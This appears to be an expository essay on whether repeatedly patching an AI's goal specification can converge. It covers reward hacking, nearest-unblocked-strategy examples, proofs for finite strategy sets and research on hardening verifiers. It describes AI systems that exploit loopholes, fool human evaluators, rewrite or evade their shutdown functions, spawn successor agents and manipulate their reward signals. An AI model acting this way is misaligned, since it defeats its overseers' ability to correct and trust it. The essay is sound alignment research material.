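# Whether repeatedly patching an AI system's goal specification can converge

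## What patching a goal specification means, and what would count as convergence

Patching a goal specification means correcting, one fault at a time, the objective that an AI system pursues. Developers can specify that objective with a reward function (a formula that scores behaviour), a reward model (a neural network trained to predict which behaviour people would approve of), a program that checks answers, or a rule book in ordinary language. An optimizer, which may be a training algorithm, a planning program or an AI agent at work on a task, then searches for strategies that score well on the specification. Most of the research concerns reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts a system by trial and error so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy.

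A goal specification is a proxy for what its designers want, and the two rarely match everywhere. A loophole is a strategy that scores well on the proxy but that the designers would reject. Reward hacking is the use of a loophole to score well while defeating the purpose of the reward. Designers who catch a system doing this often patch the specification, changing it to forbid the strategy, and run the system again. Whether enough patches eventually produce an acceptable objective depends on the setting, on what "acceptable" means, and on how long the objective must remain acceptable.

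### The patching loop

The procedure has six steps:

1. Specify: the designer writes a goal specification.
2. Optimize: the optimizer searches its strategy space, the set of strategies it can consider, and settles on one that scores well.
3. Observe: the designer looks at the resulting behaviour, or at the plan for it.
4. Object: the designer decides that this is not what they wanted.
5. Patch: the designer changes the specification so that the strategy no longer scores well.
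6. Repeat from step 2, until the designer has no objection left.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) includes a toy case that can illustrate a patching process that ends after one patch. A household robot can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the first reward function gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Now the owner adds a reward of 1 for the bedroom. The reward function is still incomplete, since it gives nothing for the kitchen, but none of the eight possible combinations of rooms now scores higher than one the owner values more.

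Working versions of the loop differ mainly in the form of the patch. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) patch the code of verifiers that score AI agents on computing tasks. Language models fill every role in the loop. A "hacker" tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, a "fixer" rewrites the verifier to block the trick, and a "solver" attempts the task honestly to check that the new verifier still accepts real solutions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses numerical patches. People compare the behaviour of a policy trained on the proxy with that of a reference policy, and the method corrects the reward only at the steps where it had been wrongly high. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) write their patches as sentences.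 Each successful exploit of a simulated regulation adds a new rule to a list, and any strategy that breaks a listed rule earns zero.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) contrasts "ad-hoc behavioral patches" for reward hacking with structural changes such as richer reward signals, limits on how far training can move the policy, and evaluators that developers update alongside the policy. These categories overlap, because updating an evaluator in response to each new exploit is also patching, and it continues indefinitely.

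### The happiness example

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the best-known illustration of a patching loop that fails. Programmers give an AI the goal of producing human happiness, defined over states of human brains. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers improve it and add computing power. As it understands more of the world, its options come to include "administer heroin", and it begins to plan how to do so.

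The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 units of utility for any event in which the AI gives heroin to humans. The AI, now slightly smarter, turns to cocaine. The programmers penalize every drug on the official schedule of prohibited drugs, and the AI considers researching a new drug that isn't on it. With some effort, the programmers define and penalize the whole category of the AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug. The AI then plans to build an external machine to administer the drugs. When the programmers extend the category to machines, the AI plans to pay humans to do it.

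The programmers extend the penalty again to cover all involuntary administration of happiness-producing drugs, by anyone, and have to adjust the wording so that the AI does not try to close psychiatric hospitals. The AI then plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers penalize that too, and the AI goes back to helping with the garbage.

All seems well, but the AI keeps gaining intelligence and eventually becomes capable enough that nobody can edit it against its will. It then notices another option, which is to alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates and to look after the twitching bodies. None of the penalties covers this, and the programmers can no longer add one.

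Arbital gives the story a notation. In round i the AI has an objective Uᵢ, and its best attainable strategy under that objective is Xᵢ, which the programmers find undesirable. They devise a penalty Pᵢ to exclude Xᵢ and add it to the objective:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

Under Uᵢ₊₁ the AI settles for a while on something that looks acceptable. Then its strategy space expands, and the best strategy becomes Xᵢ₊₁, which resembles Xᵢ but differs by roughly enough to avoid Pᵢ. Xᵢ₊₁ is called the nearest unblocked strategy because, of the strategies the prohibition does not cover, it is the one most like the forbidden strategy. The penalty lowered the score of one region of the strategy space but did not change what made that region attractive, so nearby strategies still score well. This can happen without the AI having any malice or interest in evading rules.

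In the story, the programmers catch every plan before the AI carries it out, every edit takes effect, and the AI does not deceive them. Even with these advantages, they fail because the strategy space keeps growing and they eventually lose the ability to make edits. This is only a story, and its force depends on certain preconditions. One is a rich domain, meaning a setting with more relevant alternatives than the designer can list or check.

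The pattern can occur even if the strategy space does not grow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a shorter example in 2014, summarized on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A superintelligent AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent smile. The programmers amend the goal to exclude direct interference with facial muscles, so the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. When the patch removed its best option, the AI took the next one, and nothing suggests that it had to become smarter to do so.

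### Instance patches and class patches

The ban on heroin is an instance patch, which bans one strategy, while the ban on all forcibly administered psychoactive drugs is a class patch, which bans a whole kind of strategy. A forum essay, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, illustrates the difference with a cleaning robot that hurries and knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the owner needs more patches for red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and black vases with cloisonné enamel. The class patch "Don't break vases" would have covered all of these cases.

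One commenter on the essay objected that nobody patches so narrowly, since a child whose grandfather scolds him for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break other things. Another replied that the patches were illustrations, not realistic examples. Still, the objection illustrates the essay's goal, a system that infers the class of objectionable actions from a few instances, as the child does. Some inference of this sort is unavoidable, because even a ban on breaking white vases has to hold in every room and every light, so a patch for one instance already covers a small class of cases. It remains unclear how far the inference can extend, and whether a system trained this way would learn what people object to or merely how to manage the people who object.

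An experiment in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) suggests that an instance patch may help very little. The researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems and used a second language model to judge its answers. Several such judges accept worthless answers, including a lone "{" or a bare assurance that the answer is correct. In two training runs, the researchers added a rule rejecting the worthless pattern that the model had exploited first without the rule. The model moved to a different pattern, and the rule delayed the onset of exploitation by 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300. Two runs are a small sample, but they directly measure the effect of one patch.

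A patch can also be worded to cover a whole class of exploits but block only one of them. Liu and colleagues found that the patches language models wrote for simulated regulations often closed a shallow version of an exploit but left in place the institutional mechanism that made the exploit worthwhile. When several strategies work for the same reason, a patch is therefore better judged by how many of them it removes than by its length or the number of cases its wording covers.

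### Three senses of convergence

A patching loop converges when it reaches a specification under which the optimizer's chosen strategy is acceptable and stays acceptable. People who say that a loop has converged may be making any of three claims.

Elimination is the claim that no loophole exists any more. Skalse and colleagues supply an exact version. Let J₁(π) be the total score that a policy π can expect under the proxy, and J₂(π) the total it can expect under the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if that set contains policies π and π′ such that

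J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, moving from π to π′ improves the proxy score but makes the real outcome worse. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable. The patched reward for the cleaning robot passes this test, but only for the eight combinations of rooms. If the robot learned to push dirt under a rug, the reward would have to be checked again. The test also permits ties. Under the patched reward, a robot that leaves the kitchen dirty scores the same as one that cleans the whole house, so an owner who insists on a clean kitchen would still need to patch the reward.

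Non-discovery is the more modest claim that the optimizer now in use finds no loophole. Zhong and colleagues end their loop on this basis, declaring a task "robust against the current hacker" once the hacker fails three times in a row. A different hacker may still find a loophole. One of their tasks scored a program by its speed relative to a reference program, so an agent could win by slowing the reference down, and one exploit of this kind registered a speedup of more than 93,000 times. Hackers who could not read the verifier's code never found this approach in 49 attempts, while hackers who could read the code succeeded with it twice.

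Deterrence is the claim that loopholes remain, and the optimizer may even have found them, but it does better by taking the intended route. The idea is familiar from economics. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) considers a student who can approach a standardized test by learning the material, learning tricks specific to the test's format, or cheating. The examiner only has to design the test so that studying is the better use of the student's effort, even if tricks and cheating remain possible. The paper works out when a scoring rule can achieve this.

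The experiment by Lyu and colleagues shows something close to deterrence in a trained model. They ran pairs of training runs that differed only in their problems. One run in each pair used hard problems, which the untrained model solved about 17% of the time, and the other used easy ones, which it solved about 76% of the time. The judges accepted worthless answers equally often on both. Yet in seven of the twelve pairs, the model came to exploit a loophole only on the hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse. The training method rewards an answer by comparing it with other answers to the same problem. On easy problems, honest answers usually succeed, so a trick that fools the judge only half the time scores below average. The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources, which weakens the comparison a little.

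Elimination implies non-discovery, since no optimizer can find a loophole that does not exist. Deterrence applies to loopholes that remain, and it can hold whether or not the optimizer has found them. Non-discovery ends when a better search finds one of these loopholes. Deterrence can survive that discovery, but it fails when tasks become harder to do honestly or loopholes become easier to use.

### How a loop can go quiet without success

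All three kinds of convergence look the same to the designer, who sees nothing left to object to. Unfortunately, this can also happen for reasons other than convergence.

Evaluators may not be able to see a failure. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), human evaluators trained simulated robots by watching pairs of short video clips and choosing the better one. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. An evaluator fooled by this doesn't complain, so the loop produces no patch. The researchers eventually noticed and added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. This improved the observing step but did not change the rule for rewarding the robot.

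Or the patches may have made the system useless. A reward function that gives everything the same reward is unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because no policy outscores another under it, but it gives the cleaning robot no reason to clean. Milder cases arise in practice. To save effort on one benchmark, Zhong and colleagues checked each patched verifier against a single reference solution instead of a solver that would try varied approaches. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading code along with the real exploits, and the check missed this because the reference solution didn't use that method.

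The search for loopholes may also have been weak. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies to control cars joining a motorway in a traffic simulator. The aim was short journeys, but the policies were rewarded for a proxy, high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast but left the passengers stranded. A designer who tested only small networks would have seen nothing to patch, even though the proxy already contained this loophole.

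The answers a model already tends to produce can limit its search as much as the size of the search does. In three runs with an unaltered training set, the model that Lyu and colleagues studied never exploited a judge with known flaws, because it almost never produced the necessary worthless answers by chance. The researchers sampled 174,760 responses from the original model, and only 19 were of that kind. When they mixed such answers into the model's earlier training, all three matching runs with the same judge ended in exploitation.

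### What the evidence has to measure

Results from actual patching loops differ. Liu and colleagues conclude that patching and loophole discovery in their simulated regulations do not settle down, while Zhong and colleagues reduced the success rate of known exploits to zero on one benchmark but only partially on another. Results like these can all be correct because four quantities vary between settings.

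Whether patching converges depends partly on the number of loopholes. If it is finite, and each patch closes at least one without opening others, patching must end, though possibly after more rounds than anyone could carry out. The number of rounds could be ten or ten million, depending on how many loopholes each patch removes, and a patch can also create more loopholes than it closes. It also matters whether the strategy space is fixed, because a count of the remaining loopholes means little if the next version of the system can consider strategies that the present one cannot.

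The last quantity is whether the designer sees each failure and can still make the next patch afterward. Patching can succeed despite a great many loopholes if each one is discovered without much harm, but it fails if even one stays hidden or removes the designer's ability to respond the first time it is used, as happened in the happiness example.

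## Thought experiments: why loopholes are expected to recur in rich domains

The happiness example is a single invented story in which the programmers fail, and another author could have written it so that they succeed. Arbital argues that such failures are predictable when three preconditions all hold. Under those conditions, a designer who blocks one bad strategy should expect a similar one to take its place.

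1. *A search that reroutes when blocked.* The AI chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search that can move from a closed option to a similar one with the same attraction.
2. *A rich domain.* The designers cannot be sure that they have correctly described every alternative close to the forbidden strategy.
3. *No exact definition of value.* The designers cannot state precisely, in terms the AI can use, which outcomes they want.

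### Tic-tac-toe, chess and drugs

Suppose the designer of a tic-tac-toe program penalizes it for playing in the centre. The program then plays the next-best square. Because the board has only nine squares, the designer can check the other eight and confirm that none of them serves almost the same purpose as the centre while escaping the definition of "centre". The designer can therefore know that one patch is enough.

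A rich domain does not by itself make patching endless. Chess is so complicated that even strong players cannot always identify the winning move, and a designer who tried to specify good play by forbidding bad moves one at a time would never finish. But the rules define checkmate exactly, so the designer can make checkmate the goal and have the program find good moves by searching for it.

Arbital adds a caveat with the example of an early, weak chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. Winning is still exactly defined, but the patch doesn't fix the flaw in how the program evaluates moves. The three preconditions are therefore better read as jointly sufficient for recurrence, but not necessary.

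An exact goal also protects the designer only while the system's options stay inside the game. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this in *Human Compatible* (2019) with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo can only place stones on a simulated board of 361 points, and no move affects the code that gives it +1 for a win. Russell then imagines a far more capable version, built to maximize that reward signal, which works out that it is running on a computer and that other beings exist. It communicates with them through patterns of stones and persuades them to reprogram it so that it always receives +1. The scenario is speculative, but both versions play under the same rules of Go and differ only in the strategies available to them.

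Drugs meet all three preconditions. Many chemicals and procedures have roughly the effect that made heroin attractive to the AI, and nobody can define exactly the happiness that the programmers had in mind. Arbital compares the problem to the word "poisonous", which seems simple to people but covers a set of molecules with an extremely complicated boundary. An instruction such as "make people happy, but not in some weird, worthless way" feels simple in the same way. If designers could put everything they mean by "worthless" into the AI, that one instruction would exclude every loophole without patches. Otherwise, each patch or labelled example specifies only part of the boundary.

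The three cases describe a mechanism and where to expect it, which is about as much as thought experiments can do. They supply no quantities. The happiness example has about six rounds of patching because its author stopped there, and nobody has counted the strategies that are nearly equivalent to administering heroin. Proofs and experiments are needed to determine how fast patches use up the loopholes.

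### Patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a difficulty patch-resistant if most simple solutions only make it reappear somewhere else. The term warns against naive fixes but does not mean that the difficulty is unsolvable. Arbital traces most alleged cases to one of two sources.

One source is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to make the same intermediate steps useful. Staying switched on is such a step, since an AI that is off can't do much about any goal. In Arbital's example, designers want a working shutdown button:

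- They write a shutdown function into the AI's code. The AI can modify itself, and it deletes the function.
- They subtract a million points if the AI deletes the function or prevents it from operating. The AI lets it operate, but writes a second function that reboots the system afterwards.
- They subtract a million points if the AI continues operating after the shutdown. The AI builds another agent to pursue its goals while it is itself technically off.

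As in the happiness example, the patches do not remove the AI's underlying reason for its behavior. A more accurate description of the designers' values would not obviously help, because almost any goal would give the AI the same reason.

The other source is the complexity of value. Arbital's example resembles the happiness story, except that the designers improve the goal's central concept as well as adding bans. They begin with an AI that maximizes smiling. They first replace smiling with the brain states that usually produce smiles, and later with happiness that comes from events that naturally cause it. The AI then proposes to put everyone in a simulated world. According to Arbital, the better concepts make little difference, because the best outcome by the standard of a simple concept will almost never be good by the standard of the complicated one that people have in mind.

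Arbital supports this with an episode from the history of AI. Either a burglar or an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm. Someone who hears the alarm should suspect a burglar, but should drop that suspicion on learning of an earthquake. Researchers who represented all knowledge in formal logic struggled to write rules that allowed both inferences, and their "nonmonotonic logics" needed one special case after another. A causal model, which represents what causes what and with what probability, handles all these inferences compactly.

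The episode can support either side. The special cases stopped once researchers found a suitable representation, so a long series of patches may indicate a poor representation rather than an impossible task. A commenter on the page describes something similar in theoretical research, where every promising approach to a hard problem fails at one point until someone understands the gap. Arbital agrees that causal reasoning and mathematics have a common core, and that a system good enough at one part of mathematics would manage the rest without new special cases. It holds that human values are different because they have many independent parts, and getting one right does not fix the others. The prediction of endless patching depends on this claim about values, which the burglar alarm example does not establish.

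### The burning building

The argument predates Arbital. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building. You use a photograph to identify her and ask the pump to maximize her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her body high into the air.

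You might patch the wish by ruling out outcomes that scatter the building's materials too widely, but then she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A longer wish could also rule out outcomes where the walls crumble and the building no longer has an inside, or where the device waits until a rescue worker carries out her body. Yudkowsky writes of a "seemingly unlimited number of required patches" and compares adding them to teaching a machine arithmetic by entering one sum after another.

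Yudkowsky writes that a finite description, though not necessarily a small one, would suffice for all the judgments a person would make. This suggests that a complete specification exists for patching to converge on. But a patch records a verdict on one kind of outcome, whereas the description would contain whatever generates the verdicts. A designer who enters verdicts may therefore need vastly more entries than the description has words, just as a table of sums is endless even though the rule for addition fits on a page. He makes the same comparison with a chess program, which nobody could write by storing a move for every possible position.

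He concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality. That seems too strong for a modest task in a confined setting, as the tic-tac-toe case suggests. It is more plausible for a device that can bring about anything physically possible, because such a device could achieve the stated goal in ways that violate almost any value the wish leaves out.

### Russell's loophole principle

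Russell generalizes the idea, arguing that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring about some condition, humans will generally be unable to write prohibitions that stop it from doing so or from "doing something effectively equivalent". He is responding to the logician Moshe Vardi, who proposed giving a robot the goal "fetch the coffee while not disabling your off-switch". Such a robot could leave the switch working but surround it with a moat full of piranhas.

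Russell's evidence is tax law, which people have tried and failed to make free of loopholes for thousands of years. Arbital also uses law as an example, noting that when governments outlaw a profitable strategy, the result is often a similar strategy that barely complies, though it grants that people are a poor analogy for algorithms. The comparison with law makes the principle believable but doesn't establish its limits. Russell does not say how intelligent is "sufficiently" intelligent, so a prohibition that holds today is not evidence against his claim.

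His remedy is to change the incentive. The best way to prevent tax avoidance is to make the taxpayer want to pay, and the best way to control an AI is to make it want to defer to people. He argues that uncertainty about human preferences can produce this. In his example, a robot could book its owner an expensive hotel. It thinks that the value of the booking to her is equally likely to lie anywhere from −40 to +60, so booking at once is worth +10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Alternatively, it can explain the plan and let her switch it off if she dislikes it. There is a 40% chance that she stops it, and a 60% chance that she lets it proceed, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average:

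0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18

Waiting beats booking, so this robot has no reason to dig a moat.

The robot keeps this incentive only while it remains uncertain, and it can become certain of something false. Suppose it assumes from the start that its owner values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when she actually values it at 12. The more it observes her, the surer it becomes that the answer is 25. Similarly, if the robot works from a long list of environmental concerns that omits the colour of the sky, it will turn the sky orange if doing so helps a little with sea level and rainfall. The omission has the same effect as a missing patch. Russell's solution is never to rule out in advance anything that people might care about, but he knew of no working system that did this.

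### Whether anyone would build such a system

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the argument in a comment on the Arbital page. He agreed that a system built to maximize X, with an ad hoc penalty to rule out some bad solutions, looks "totally doomed", so he doubted that anyone would build one. He expected reasonable people to work on designs that could succeed or that fail for subtle reasons, rather than keep repairing one that plainly can't work. In his view, designers who want something they can't define explicitly need a system that doesn't maximize anything explicitly defined. He therefore took the argument as a case against one approach, and suspected that AI researchers who dismiss the problem often mean only that advanced systems won't have explicit goals of this kind. He wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed.

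Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether advanced AI systems will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would. He expected Christiano to say no and to cite approval-directed agents, a proposed design in which an AI takes the actions its overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky expected that these agents would also turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out the architecture in more detail. He promised to edit the article to make the role of maximizing in a rich domain explicit.

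Researchers still patch explicit scoring rules, as the repaired benchmark verifiers of Zhong and colleagues show. But those verifiers score present-day systems on narrow tasks, and Christiano was writing about designs for much more capable systems. His reply limits the mechanism to explicit objectives. A designer who penalizes strategies in such an objective should still expect more loopholes, but a separate argument is needed for designs that avoid explicit objectives.

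### Whether a system could infer the rule

Stuart Armstrong, who devised the vase-breaking robot, hoped that a system could infer the general rule behind its patches. Ideally, it would learn unwritten restrictions, such as not imprisoning small children, from bans on quite different actions.

One commenter thought that neural networks might learn the general rule without help, because they tend to learn the simplest pattern that fits their training data. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, so a network should learn that instead. Another agreed about the vases but pointed out that the undesirable pattern is sometimes simpler. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "reward comes when someone presses the button" fits the data perfectly and is much simpler than any account of why they press it. A system that learned this would try to control the button. More patches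 would not help if people expressed them through the same button, since each would fit the simple explanation just as well.

Arbital gives a pessimistic assessment of learning from examples, because people could not label enough of them to cover every dimension of value. That objection is somewhat weaker if a system already knows most of what people value from other sources. In a 2024 note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky says he never meant that a superintelligent AI would fail to understand human values. He writes that the essay is about how much has to go into what an AI wants, and that an AI can predict people's judgments accurately without caring about them.

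A commenter on the essay replied that specifying human values now seemed easier than Yudkowsky had made it look. Yudkowsky conceded that a perfect black box for evaluating outcomes could simplify some approaches, but he still thought them too hard because nobody knows how to point an AI at a chosen goal. Even an imperfect black box would make patching much easier, since a single evaluator that detects most bad outcomes can replace a long list of bans. However, the evaluator may still fail under a powerful search for its mistakes.

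### Whether the problem comes from the design

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argue in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) that the trouble comes from designs in which an "actor" proposes plans, a "grader" scores them, and the actor mainly or only seeks a high score. Such an actor has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. Considering more plans makes this worse, because the highest-rated of many options tends to be one that the grader has overrated. With three options the error is usually small, but a search through every possible plan will find the grader's worst mistakes.

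One thought experiment compares two ways a mother could motivate her son to work hard at school. In the first, she makes him care about her evaluation of his work. As he grows cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and thinks better of her son when he spends time near the teacher. Eventually he finds that strange scribbles on a blackboard, viewed with his head at a certain angle, would make her rate his work ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. In the second, she makes him care about working hard. He may be just as clever, but he has no reason to look for the scribbles, because they would not get any work done.

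On this account, patching the grader is hopeless against a sufficiently capable actor. A rule that gives suspicious plans the lowest score only restates the original task, which was to score every possible plan correctly. Turner and Baker also don't expect much from improving the grader as the actor improves. Checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, but they doubt this holds when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs the plan to deceive it.

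They also doubt that simple goals are any safer than complicated ones, and tic-tac-toe is one of their examples. The apparent conflict with Arbital comes from a difference in setting. Arbital's program chooses among nine squares in an idealized game, while their superintelligent actor can do anything in the physical world to raise its score. If they are right, loopholes will recur wherever the space of real-world plans is large enough, even without complexity of value.

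Turner concludes more broadly in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* that robust grading is "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". One critic replied that the conflict between designer and machine remains but is harder to see. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to value diamonds, but the AI's idea of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's. The AI may then fill the world with something it sincerely counts as diamonds, which the programmer would regard as exploiting a loophole. Turner and Baker accept that the hard-working son could go wrong for other reasons, since a superintelligent agent's values still matter.

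Their distinction concerns what motivates a finished system, so it does not rule out training with a reward, but it changes what patches to that reward have to achieve. If training can produce a system that cares about the intended result, the reward has to be right only in the situations the system meets until it is capable enough to steer its own training. Those are far fewer than all the plans it could imagine. However, the parable assumes that the mother can choose which son she gets, and a developer who rewards good work may end up with a system that cares about the reward.

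## Proofs for fixed, finite sets of strategies

If the optimizer chooses from a fixed, finite set of strategies, a short proof shows how many patches the loop needs and under what assumptions.

### When the loop must end

Suppose the optimizer always picks the highest-scoring strategy that the designer has not yet banned. If the choice is unacceptable, the designer bans that one strategy and runs the optimizer again. This loop must end with an acceptable strategy if five conditions hold:

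1. The set of strategies is finite and does not change.
2. At least one strategy in it is acceptable.
3. The designer recognizes every unacceptable choice and never bans an acceptable one.
4. No unacceptable choice does so much damage that the designer cannot make the next patch.
5. Each ban is permanent, and it neither adds strategies nor raises the score of any existing one.

To see why, take the acceptable strategy with the highest proxy score and call it a. Let k be the number of unacceptable strategies that score higher than a. The designer never bans a, so it always remains available. As long as any of the k strategies are left, the optimizer picks the best of them and the designer bans it. Each round lowers k by one, and nothing raises it again. After k rounds a has the highest score, the optimizer picks it, and the designer has nothing left to object to. (If some unacceptable strategies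 tie with a, the designer may have to ban those too.)

Consider a cleaning robot whose proxy is the weight of dirt it collects in a day. It has five strategies:

| Strategy | Dirt collected | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Tip its dustbin onto the floor and vacuum up the same dirt, over and over | 900 g | No |
| Knock over the flowerpots and vacuum up the soil | 700 g | No |
| Vacuum the house | 300 g | Yes |
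| Vacuum out the cat's litter tray | 200 g | No |
| Stay on the charging dock | 0 g | Yes |

Two unacceptable strategies score higher than vacuuming the house, so the loop ends after the owner bans those two. The loop has reached deterrence without elimination, because the unacceptable litter tray strategy is still allowed but scores lower than vacuuming, so the robot doesn't choose it.

A weaker optimizer might overlook the flowerpots at first, settle on vacuuming the house after one ban, and discover the flowerpots a month later. The loop would then seem to have ended before it had. But each ban still removes one of the three unacceptable strategies, so the owner never needs more than three bans, however erratically the robot searches.

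### What happens when a condition fails

If the robot gains new abilities, the count starts again. For example, an update that lets it open cupboards adds strategies that no earlier ban covers. The programmers in the happiness example lost their progress in the same way.

The second condition fails if the owner decides that vacuuming the house scratches the floor and that a robot on its dock is a waste of money. She then bans all five strategies, and the robot can do nothing, because patching can't add a good strategy.

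Recognition fails if the robot knocks over the flowerpots while the owner is out, and she comes home to a clean floor, doesn't notice the missing soil, and stops patching after one ban. She may also ban too much, for example by writing a rule against the dustbin trick that is so broad it rules out vacuuming the house as well. The loop still ends after she bans the flowerpot and litter tray tricks, but the robot then stays in its dock.

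The fourth condition fails if the robot tips its dustbin over a lit stove and burns the house down, killing the owner. The accident reveals exactly what to forbid, but the proof holds only if she survives two bad choices.

The last condition can fail in two ways. First, the robot might be able to remember only one rule. The owner bans the dustbin trick, and the robot turns to the flowerpots. She bans those, which overwrites the first rule, and the robot goes back to the dustbin. It can alternate between the two forever, even though it has only five strategies. Second, instead of banning anything, the owner might add 100 points whenever the robot passes a flowerpot without touching it. The robot then circles a flowerpot all day. It could always have done this, but the strategy scored nothing until her patch made it the best one.

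### Why a finite number of rounds can be too many

Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes/no choices, such as whether to work at night and whether to open the windows. There are then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible plans. If 1% of them are unacceptable, a designer who bans them one at a time may need about 10,500 rounds, or almost 29 years at one round a day. With 40 choices and the same 1%, the designer may need about 11 billion rounds. Go also has a finite number of positions, but far too many for anyone to check.

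These figures are for the worst case, in which the proxy ranks every unacceptable plan above every acceptable one. If the ranking were unrelated to acceptability, the top plan would be acceptable 99% of the time and the designer would rarely need a patch. Real proxies fall between these two cases and can be close to the worst one. For example, rewarding a robot for the dirt it collects favours strategies that spread dirt around. The designer can therefore infer little about the number of rounds from the share of unacceptable plans without also knowing where the proxy ranks them.

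A class patch can remove far more plans in one round, just as one ban on breaking vases replaces a separate ban for each colour of vase. Suppose the designer bans a combination of three choices, such as working at night with the windows open and the alarm off. The other 17 choices remain free, so the patch removes 2¹⁷ = 131,072 plans, an eighth of the total. Only about 10,500 plans are unacceptable, so more than 120,000 of the banned plans were acceptable. This loss might be tolerable if at least one of the more than 900,000 remaining plans does the job well.

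A narrower class patch rules out fewer acceptable plans. A ban on a combination of seven choices covers 8,192 plans, and if all of them are unacceptable, it replaces 8,192 separate bans without removing any acceptable plans. This works only if the unacceptable plans have something in common. If they follow no pattern, every broad ban removes mostly acceptable plans, and the designer must either lose those plans or write thousands of narrow patches.

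### Learning an objective from corrections

A system could use each correction to work out which objective the designer has in mind, instead of adding bans to a list. Suppose it starts with a finite list of candidate objectives, each of which classifies every strategy as acceptable or unacceptable. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a "majority vote" method, often called the halving algorithm, and credits the underlying result to Barzdin and Freivald (1972).

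The system keeps every candidate that agrees with all the corrections so far, and treats a strategy as acceptable only if more than half of the remaining candidates permit it. When the designer corrects one of its verdicts, the system discards every candidate that implied the wrong verdict. That is always at least half of them, because the system followed the majority. If it starts with N candidates, at most N/2ᵏ remain after k corrections. At least one must remain, since the right objective never contradicts a correction, so

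k ≤ log₂ N

With 1,048,576 candidate objectives, the system needs at most 20 corrections. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 10,500 bans in the earlier example, which involved a million plans rather than a million candidate objectives. Those plans can be sorted into acceptable and unacceptable in 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways. If the system treats every one of these ways as a candidate, it is guaranteed only to need at most 1,048,576 corrections, or one for every plan. The halving algorithm needs few corrections when the designer can rule out nearly all conceivable objectives before it starts.

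Suppose the designer knows that the only problem is some combination of three choices, but can't say which. There are 1,140 ways to pick three choices out of 20 and eight ways to set them, which makes 9,120 candidates. The system can now find the right one with at most 13 corrections, in effect working out a class patch from individual complaints.

The guarantee doesn't hold if the right objective isn't on the list. If the designer objects to a combination of four choices, the system may discard all 9,120 candidates, or settle on one that fits the corrections but is wrong elsewhere. Russell's robot settled on a wrong objective when it became certain that a paperclip was worth 25 cents. One mistaken correction can do similar damage, because the algorithm permanently discards the right objective.

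A further obstacle, Angluin points out, is that storing an explicit list of candidates is infeasible in most domains. She gives a shortcut for some kinds of rules, including those made up entirely of bans on small combinations of choices. With 20 choices, there are 9,920 possible bans on combinations of up to three. The system begins with all of them in force, so it permits nothing. Whenever the designer points out an acceptable plan that the system refuses, the system lifts every ban that the plan violates. The first correction lifts 1,350 bans, and every later one lifts at least one, so the process needs fewer than 9,920 corrections.

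If the designer's rule has this form, the system never permits an unacceptable plan while it is learning. Its only mistakes are refusing acceptable plans. To correct these mistakes, the designer has to notice good plans that the system never tries, which may be harder than objecting to a bad plan they can see.

### When each correction teaches little

Angluin also proves that some objectives are almost impossible to learn quickly. Suppose exactly one of the 1,048,576 plans is acceptable and the system must always guess a specific plan. Each "no" rules out only the plan just guessed, so the system may need 1,048,575 guesses.

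The halving algorithm avoids this only because the designer already knows the combination. No plan is acceptable according to more than half of the candidates, so the system first guesses that nothing is acceptable. The designer can correct that guess only by pointing to the acceptable plan, so the system needs just one correction. In an ordinary patching loop, the designer sees a bad plan and rejects it, but may not know what a good one would look like.

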